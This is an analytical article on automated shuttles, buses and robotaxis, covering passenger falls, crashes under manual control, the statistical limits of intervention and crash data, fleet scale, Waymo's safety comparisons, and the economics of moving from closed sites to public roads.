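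Low speed protects passengers much less than it protects pedestrians, because a slower shuttle stops in less time but can brake just as hard. Suppose a shuttle brakes at 0.6 g from 11 km/h, and a passenger sits on a smooth seat whose friction can slow the body at no more than 0.3 g. When the shuttle stops, after about half a second, the passenger has slid 40 cm forward, about the depth of a seat, and is still moving at 5.5 km/h. If the shuttle had braked at 0.3 g or less, the passenger would have stayed in place.

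Human drivers cause such falls too. In September 2022 a car cut in front of a Tokyo city bus that had just left a stop, and the driver braked hard from 18 km/h. A standing passenger in her seventies fell and broke her wrist and ribs, according to Tokyo's transport bureau. The driver had a good reason to brake, and the injury was worse than the one in Columbus.

Any comparison of automated and ordinary buses therefore has to count passenger falls on both. Many automated trials don't let anyone stand, so a low number of falls may reflect the seating rules rather than the driving. Preventing falls also conflicts with preventing collisions with pedestrians. A more sensitive system misses fewer people in the road but makes more unnecessary stops, each of which can throw a passenger or surprise the driver behind.

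### When a person was driving

In December 2021 a shuttle left the road and hit a tree in Whitby, Ontario. The attendant, the only person on board, was critically injured. This is the most serious known injury in a small public shuttle of this kind. Early reports described a self-driving vehicle crash, but the police found that the shuttle was in manual mode.

Something similar happened in April 2026 in Yahiko, a village in north-western Japan. The operator of the village's bus switched to manual driving, and the bus mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians. The bus had already caused two accidents. A committee appointed by the village presented a draft report on 26 November, summarised in The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*. In the draft, the committee criticises the village's risk assessment, the lack of training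 in taking over, an unclear division of duties with the contractor, and a culture that put showing results ahead of safety. Most of these faults are unrelated to software, and a village council running its first self-driving bus could easily repeat them.

At a staging area for the Osaka Expo in April 2025, an error message appeared on the dashboard of an automated bus. The driver switched to manual operation, let two passengers off and left the seat to fetch a phone and look up the manual. The bus rolled down a gentle slope into a concrete wall, according to The Machine Record's *An Osaka Metro autonomous EV bus rolled into a concrete wall*. Osaka Metro suspended all five of its automated buses while it investigated driver error and a mechanical fault as possible causes.

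Control can also be shared between the automated system and an operator. At the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics in August 2021, a Toyota shuttle with two staff on board stopped by itself at a junction, and the operator set it moving again as a visually impaired judo athlete was stepping onto the crossing. The shuttle detected the athlete and braked, and the operator also pressed the emergency brake, but the shuttle touched the athlete at 1 to 2 km/h. The athlete fell, was bruised and missed the competition. The village's operators resumed the service five days later with more staff at the crossings. MLIT published an investigation in September 2023 that aimed to find causes, not to assign liability, and used four fixed phrases to show how certain each finding was.

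A company can fairly leave the crashes in Whitby and Yahiko out of its automated driving record, but a town deciding whether to buy such a service should include them, because staff take over in the hardest moments. They often have little practice and sometimes use a hand-held controller instead of a steering wheel. Removing the safety driver would prevent some of these crashes, but someone would still have to move the vehicle when it got stuck.

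### What does an intervention rate tell you?

Trials usually produce too few crashes to analyse, so operators report interventions. These numbers are hard to compare because operators measure different things. ANA counts the times its tractors at Haneda needed help, while Stavanger's 99% autonomy appears to be the share of driving done autonomously. Road conditions also affect the numbers. The Las Vegas shuttle could not leave its mapped path, so the attendant had to steer it round every vehicle stopped in the lane, and its intervention rate would have depended on local parking habits as much as on the software.

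Converting an intervention rate into a crash rate also requires knowing how many interventions prevented a crash. Suppose a safety driver takes over once every 5 km, and one takeover in 100 prevents an injury crash. The driver then prevents one every 500 km, or 2,000 per million kilometres. If human bus drivers on that route have 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres, as assumed for the invented town bus, the safety driver would have to catch all but about one in 6,700 of these moments to match them. Safety drivers in Gothenburg and Hachioji each missed one, for understandable reasons.

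### Too few kilometres

In its year-long Las Vegas pilot, the shuttle operated for 1,515 hours and carried 32,827 riders, and its only reported collision was the minor one with the lorry. Its top speed was 25 km/h, so it covered less than 38,000 km. Over that distance, human drivers with 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres would have had about a 1% chance of an injury crash. A shuttle 20 times as dangerous would still have had an 80% chance of finishing the year without one. By the 3/n rule, the record rules out only rates above about 80 injury crashes per million kilometres, more than 250 times the assumed human rate.

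If three buses in Tampere had each driven 100 km a day since the safety drivers left on 24 June, they would have covered about 49,000 km by early December. Human drivers would average 0.015 injury crashes over that distance, so a record with no injury crashes would provide almost no information about the buses' safety.

Low mileage also makes it hard to estimate a collision rate from one crash. If the Gothenburg bus had driven 3,000 km on its second route before the tram hit it, the 95% confidence interval for its collision rate would run from one every 540 km to one every 120,000 km. If ordinary city buses have a collision of some kind, including broken mirrors, once every 50,000 km, their rate falls within that range, and the crash doesn't prove that the automated bus was worse. The regulator based its decision on the cause of the crash, and a single crash is much better evidence of a cause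 than of a rate.

Combining many trials helps only if everyone agrees on what to count. Suppose 100 Japanese projects each drive 5,000 km a year, for a total of 500,000 km. At the assumed human rate, they would have an injury crash about once in seven years. Japan had two within eight months, in Hachioji and Yahiko. The chance of two or more in a year would be about 1%, which suggests that the trials are more dangerous than ordinary buses. If Yahiko is excluded because a person was driving, the chance of at least one crash in a year is 14%, which is only weak evidence of greater danger. If the projects drove ten times as far, two crashes would not be unusual.

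American crash reports do not include how far each company's vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

The distances stay short partly because a single fault can stop a small service for months. In Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, a Navya bus was out of action for about five months of a trial that ran from September 2022 to June 2023. According to The Machine Record's *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months*, the bus had trouble establishing its position, and spare parts and repairers were unavailable for a long time after Navya ran into financial difficulties in January 2023. Kumamoto had to send its damaged bus to a workshop near Tokyo and postponed the start of public service indefinitely. The bus in Kinosaki only scraped a wall, but the city did not expect to restart the trial in 2026, Kobe Shimbun reported on 5 December.

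The crashes in Las Vegas, Gothenburg and Kinosaki all happened on the first day with passengers. If crashes were spread evenly over a year-long trial, each would have had a 1 in 365 chance of falling on that day. Staff and other road users may be least prepared at the start. But reporters also attend launches, and a minor crash later in a trial may not make the news, so the pattern could be due as much to publicity as to inexperience.

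## Did closed routes come first, and does their success carry over to ordinary roads?

Driverless vehicles started on closed sites, but robotaxis reached ordinary streets before driverless buses did. Ports, mines and a busway all had vehicles with nobody on board before the first robotaxi drove without a person in 2017. Driverless bus lines in mixed traffic followed only around 2025, when robotaxis were already carrying the public in several cities.

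| Setting | First vehicles with nobody on board | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | 1993, Rotterdam | Terminals in at least six countries |
| Dedicated busways | 1999, Rotterdam | A few short lines, such as Eiheiji's three carts |
| Mines | 2008, Chile and Australia | 5,684 trucks, some not yet driving themselves |
| Robotaxi areas | 2017, Phoenix (open to the public from 2020) | Thousands of cars in the US and China |
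| Airports | December 2019 or later, Hong Kong | About 70 vehicles in Hong Kong and 10 at three other airports |
| Bus lines in mixed traffic | By July 2025, Kamishihoro; June 2026, Tampere | A few small buses |

Closed sites came first mainly because their owners could remove the difficult part of the task, so their early dates are weak evidence that driving skills develop there and then spread. Rotterdam's port vehicles followed markers in the ground, the mine trucks relied on position reports from other vehicles, and neither had to recognise cyclists. Airport tractors and the newer port trucks, which share lanes with human drivers, arrived after the first driverless robotaxis.

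### How large have robotaxi services become?

Waymo served 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had reached about 4,000 cars in October, and the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf (2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars give over half a million paid rides a week, according to Timbro. California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September, according to regulator's data in Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

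Chinese companies run fleets of similar size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) puts WeRide's fleet at over 1,800 vehicles in July, which may include its buses and street sweepers. Baidu's cars drove about 34 million km in the third quarter, and the company was active in 30 cities by October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

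These services are still small next to ordinary public transport. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day. At one passenger per ride, 112 town buses would carry as many people if each picked up 40 passengers an hour for 16 hours a day. In California, the robotaxis also cover nearly half their distance with nobody inside, as Hubbard points out. Pony AI lost 68.7 million dollars on its operations in the third quarter, on revenue of 44.6 million.

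The largest driverless fleet on public roads may be one that carries no passengers. The Beijing company Neolix reports more than 32,000 level 4 delivery vans and 300 million km of driving, according to *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* (Ang, 2026). Its routes are far from closed, since the vans enter fish markets, building-material markets and housing estates. Carrying only goods helped Neolix because the vans can brake as hard as necessary, and a stranded van delays parcels instead of people.

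### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Two groups have compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities:

| Who made the comparison | Driverless distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 437 million km to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund | About 80 million km, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |

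Waymo counts every crash in which somebody reported an injury, regardless of fault. It compares this count with police records of crashes by human drivers, which it adjusts upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. These methods are reasonable, but Waymo chose all of them itself.

The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, although they had to use its mileage figures because no other company publishes enough. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash that companies had reported to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. At least two of the three had to agree. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. The judgement is subjective,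 but the result for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's own.

Their figures differ more for individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds there. The two figures cover different outcomes and years. The IIHS benchmark also covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in the city centre. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but from a small sample.

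*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of insurance claims also found substantial reductions for Waymo. Insurance prices in China are consistent with that finding. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Baidu's chief executive claimed at a summit that the company's robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), but his remark is much weaker evidence than a study that others can check.

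A restricted service area did not make every robotaxi safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed significantly more often. Both companies had permission to run in the same city, so the difference lay in the companies and their systems.

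No bus operator has comparable evidence. Thirty of the invented town buses would need about 400 years to drive as far as Waymo has.

### Why did buses fall behind?

The driver's wage is part of the answer. If a driver costs 30 euros an hour, a taxi that makes two trips an hour has to recover 15 euros from each trip, while a bus that picks up 40 passengers an hour has to recover only 75 cents from each passenger. Automation can therefore make a taxi ride much cheaper, but it barely lowers the cost of a bus ride unless the bus is nearly empty.

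Most of the small saving from removing the driver goes to paying an attendant. If the attendant costs 24 euros an hour, the company saves 6 euros an hour, or about 35,000 euros a year for a bus that runs 112 hours a week. With nobody on board and one remote employee for every three buses, it would save about 116,000 euros a year per bus. The company has to pay for sensors, software, mapping and repairs out of these savings. Under China's staffing rule for buses, there is no wage saving.

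Route-by-route approval adds a cost that few vehicles share. Suppose it costs 1 million euros to map, test and approve the town bus's 5 km line. Five buses are enough for a departure every eight minutes, so the cost is 200,000 euros per bus. If a robotaxi company spent ten times as much on a whole district and ran 500 cars there, the cost would be 20,000 euros per car.

Small orders also discourage manufacturers. UITP, the international association of public transport, estimates in *Automated Mobility* (2026) that manufacturers need demand for several tens of thousands of vehicles to have a viable business. It criticises the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles a year and reports that only three member states had comprehensive laws for automated services in July 2025. Grants usually pay for short pilots with rented vehicles, and the service ends when the money runs out.

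The early shuttles were too slow for most bus lines. Navya went into receivership in early 2023, and two other firms, Gaussin and Macnica, bought its business. Local Motors, the American maker of the shuttle that hit a tree in Whitby, closed in January 2022. These failures left customers such as Trelleborg with vehicles that few people could repair.

Robotaxi developers failed too. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. But the survivors had investors who could pay for more than a decade of losses. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened to the public only in 2020. Pony AI survived partly on freight. In 2024 its trucks earned about 40 million dollars and its robotaxis about 7 million, according to Huxiu. A shuttle company whose customers were towns with one-year grants had no comparable source of money.

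### The case for automating public transport anyway

UITP's strongest argument is that many operators cannot find enough drivers. When a driver's job goes unfilled, the operator has to cancel buses. An automated bus would therefore be useful even with an attendant on board, provided that the attendant doesn't need a bus driver's licence, as on Hitachi's busway.

UITP therefore wants governments to put level 4 vehicles of every size into public transport, from on-demand shuttles to full-size buses. It asks them to pay for large fleets instead of isolated pilots, and asks cities to pool their orders so that makers can design for one market. Its members would receive much of that money. UITP gives no figures for the shortage, so its position doesn't show how many buses automation would keep running.

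One of its suggestions is to automate the movement of buses around the depot for refuelling and cleaning, which takes up part of each driver's shift. If automation saved 20 minutes a day for each of thirty buses, it would free ten hours of driving time a day, enough for almost two full-time employees. The buses would be empty and would stay off public roads, on a closed site that the bus company already owns.

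UITP is interested in bus lines, but it lists narrow ODDs among the obstacles and says operators should expand them. It also points out that the most successful services have put large numbers of vehicles into mixed traffic.

### What carries over from a closed site?

The vehicle carries over most easily from closed routes to ordinary roads. The Karsan bus that Adastec automated runs in Stavanger, and UITP reports the same combination at Rotterdam The Hague Airport and in Paris. Its steering, brakes and doors have to work the same way everywhere, so finding a fault at the airport also helps the operator in the city.

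Fault handling carries over only partly to ordinary roads. A system that detects a failed lidar on a fenced site will also detect one on a high street, but there it has to find a safe place to stop as well.

Control rooms and safety management carry over to ordinary roads more easily than the driving or the response to a fault. A bus company can use what Western Australia's mines learned about restarting a vehicle while someone is climbing aboard, and it can copy the way airlines and airports record each intervention. But it cannot copy a mine's power to decide who may enter the road, or Hong Kong airport's power to make every other driver give way.

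Public trust develops where people can ride in the vehicles. A container terminal could run for 30 years without an injury, and hardly anyone outside the port would know. Distrust spreads more easily than trust. Teoh and colleagues describe how two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

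Experience of how other people behave is the hardest to transfer, as Vy found when it ran Stavanger's bus model among Gothenburg's trams. The writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing critic of driverless cars, makes a similar argument about robotaxis in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026). His example is Holborn station, where hundreds of people cross the roads all day and a cautious car might never get through. He also describes cycling past a test car that had stopped in a single-lane street, apparently unable to determine whether a parking car was in its way. London's test cars still have safety drivers.

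Driverless taxis already work in the centre of Guangzhou. Wolmar overlooks this in concluding that results from American cities will not hold in crowded European ones. But Chinese companies publish less about crashes, so it is harder to tell how well their cars cope with crowds there.

Safety at higher speeds also needs separate evidence. Both comparisons of Waymo with human drivers leave out motorways, so a good record on city streets does not show that the same car is safe at 110 km/h, where its braking distance is more than seven times as long as at 40 km/h.

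### Who has moved to wider roads?

There is no well-documented case of a developer moving a driving system from a port or mine to ordinary streets without a driver. Volvo supplied the trucks at the Norwegian limestone mine, but for motorway freight it partnered in 2021 with Aurora, which had developed its driving system for public roads. Volvo could still reuse its experience of building and running driverless trucks. Navya did move from a single line to a small network at the hospital estate in Geneva, after engineers rebuilt the navigation.

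Moving from one city to another has worked much better. In 2020 Waymo's cars drove about 119,000 km in Phoenix without a driver, and by 2024 they drove 33.6 million km a year there. In San Francisco, Waymo went from a similar start in 2022 to 21.7 million km in two years, according to figures cited by Teoh and colleagues. More money and more cars explain part of this, so the faster growth doesn't prove that the driving skills transferred.

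The crash rates are better evidence. Waymo's injury crash rate ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 per million km across five cities, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.2 to 4.2. Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five. Austin had the lowest rate and Atlanta the second highest, so there is no clear sign that Waymo's cars drive worse in cities they entered recently. The overall reduction in injury crashes has also held up as the service spread. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an early comparison by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 11 million km. After 437 million km, the figure is 82%.

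Pony AI started a ride-hailing service in Zagreb in April 2026 and began driverless trips for invited passengers there in September. Stavanger's bus got permission to run without a safety driver four years after it first carried passengers. Pony AI had the advantage that its passengers are seated, and it had already run driverless taxis in China, so it arrived with most of its experience. By the end of October its cars had driven over 200,000 km in Zagreb, which would take one town bus about five and a half years.

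Some companies are now moving in the opposite direction, from streets to restricted areas. Pony AI is preparing to run trucks in Mawan, a port district of Shenzhen, and says it applies what it learns in simulation to both its taxis and its trucks. Baidu is testing cars with nobody inside on Hong Kong's airport island.

### Narrow first or broad first?

Supporters of widening the domain step by step can point out that each step produces a working service, income and evidence about that road, and that any failure happens at 15 km/h in one place. The danger is that engineers solve the first step with methods that don't work for the second. Stone barriers, induction cables and Navya's "virtual rail" all made a narrow service possible, but none of them helps a vehicle choose its own path around a parked van.

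The Chinese company DeepRoute.ai chose to collect broad data first. By its own count, more than 600,000 private cars carry its driver assistance system, and in 2026 it started robotaxi services in three cities, according to Ang. If each of these cars drove for an hour a day, the fleet would meet an event that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving 60 times a day, while thirty town buses would meet it once every seven weeks.

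But those cars have human drivers, who take over when things become difficult. The data show what a person did, which may not be what the system should do with nobody on board, and they contain little about how to stop safely after a fault. A council also can't judge from the size of the fleet whether the system can handle a particular school crossing. Liu Xuan, a vice president of DeepRoute.ai, expects driverless vehicles at large scale within three years but accepts that the company still needs more data on rare situations.

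The robotaxi companies that have grown fastest build software that can handle many kinds of street and doesn't depend on being confined to one area. They carry passengers only in areas where they have tested it, then enlarge those areas. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo added about 650 square kilometres within a week. In Guangzhou, Pony AI joined two separate zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres.

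The American company Glydways has chosen to run its small electric cars only on narrow guideways that nothing else can enter. It claims a capacity of 10,000 people an hour in each direction, which would require a car every 1.4 seconds if each carried four people. Such short gaps are plausible only if nobody can step out in front of the cars, so the system depends on the guideway for its capacity.

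A bus company could follow the robotaxi approach by buying a system that has learned from many cities and running it on one line. UITP reports that operators struggle to do this because few suppliers have robust systems. Pony AI's work on both taxis and trucks suggests that one system can learn to drive vehicles of different sizes, though the company has an interest in saying so. A system trained in cars would still need to brake more gently for standing passengers, take a wider path through bends, and learn to pull up to a crowded kerb.
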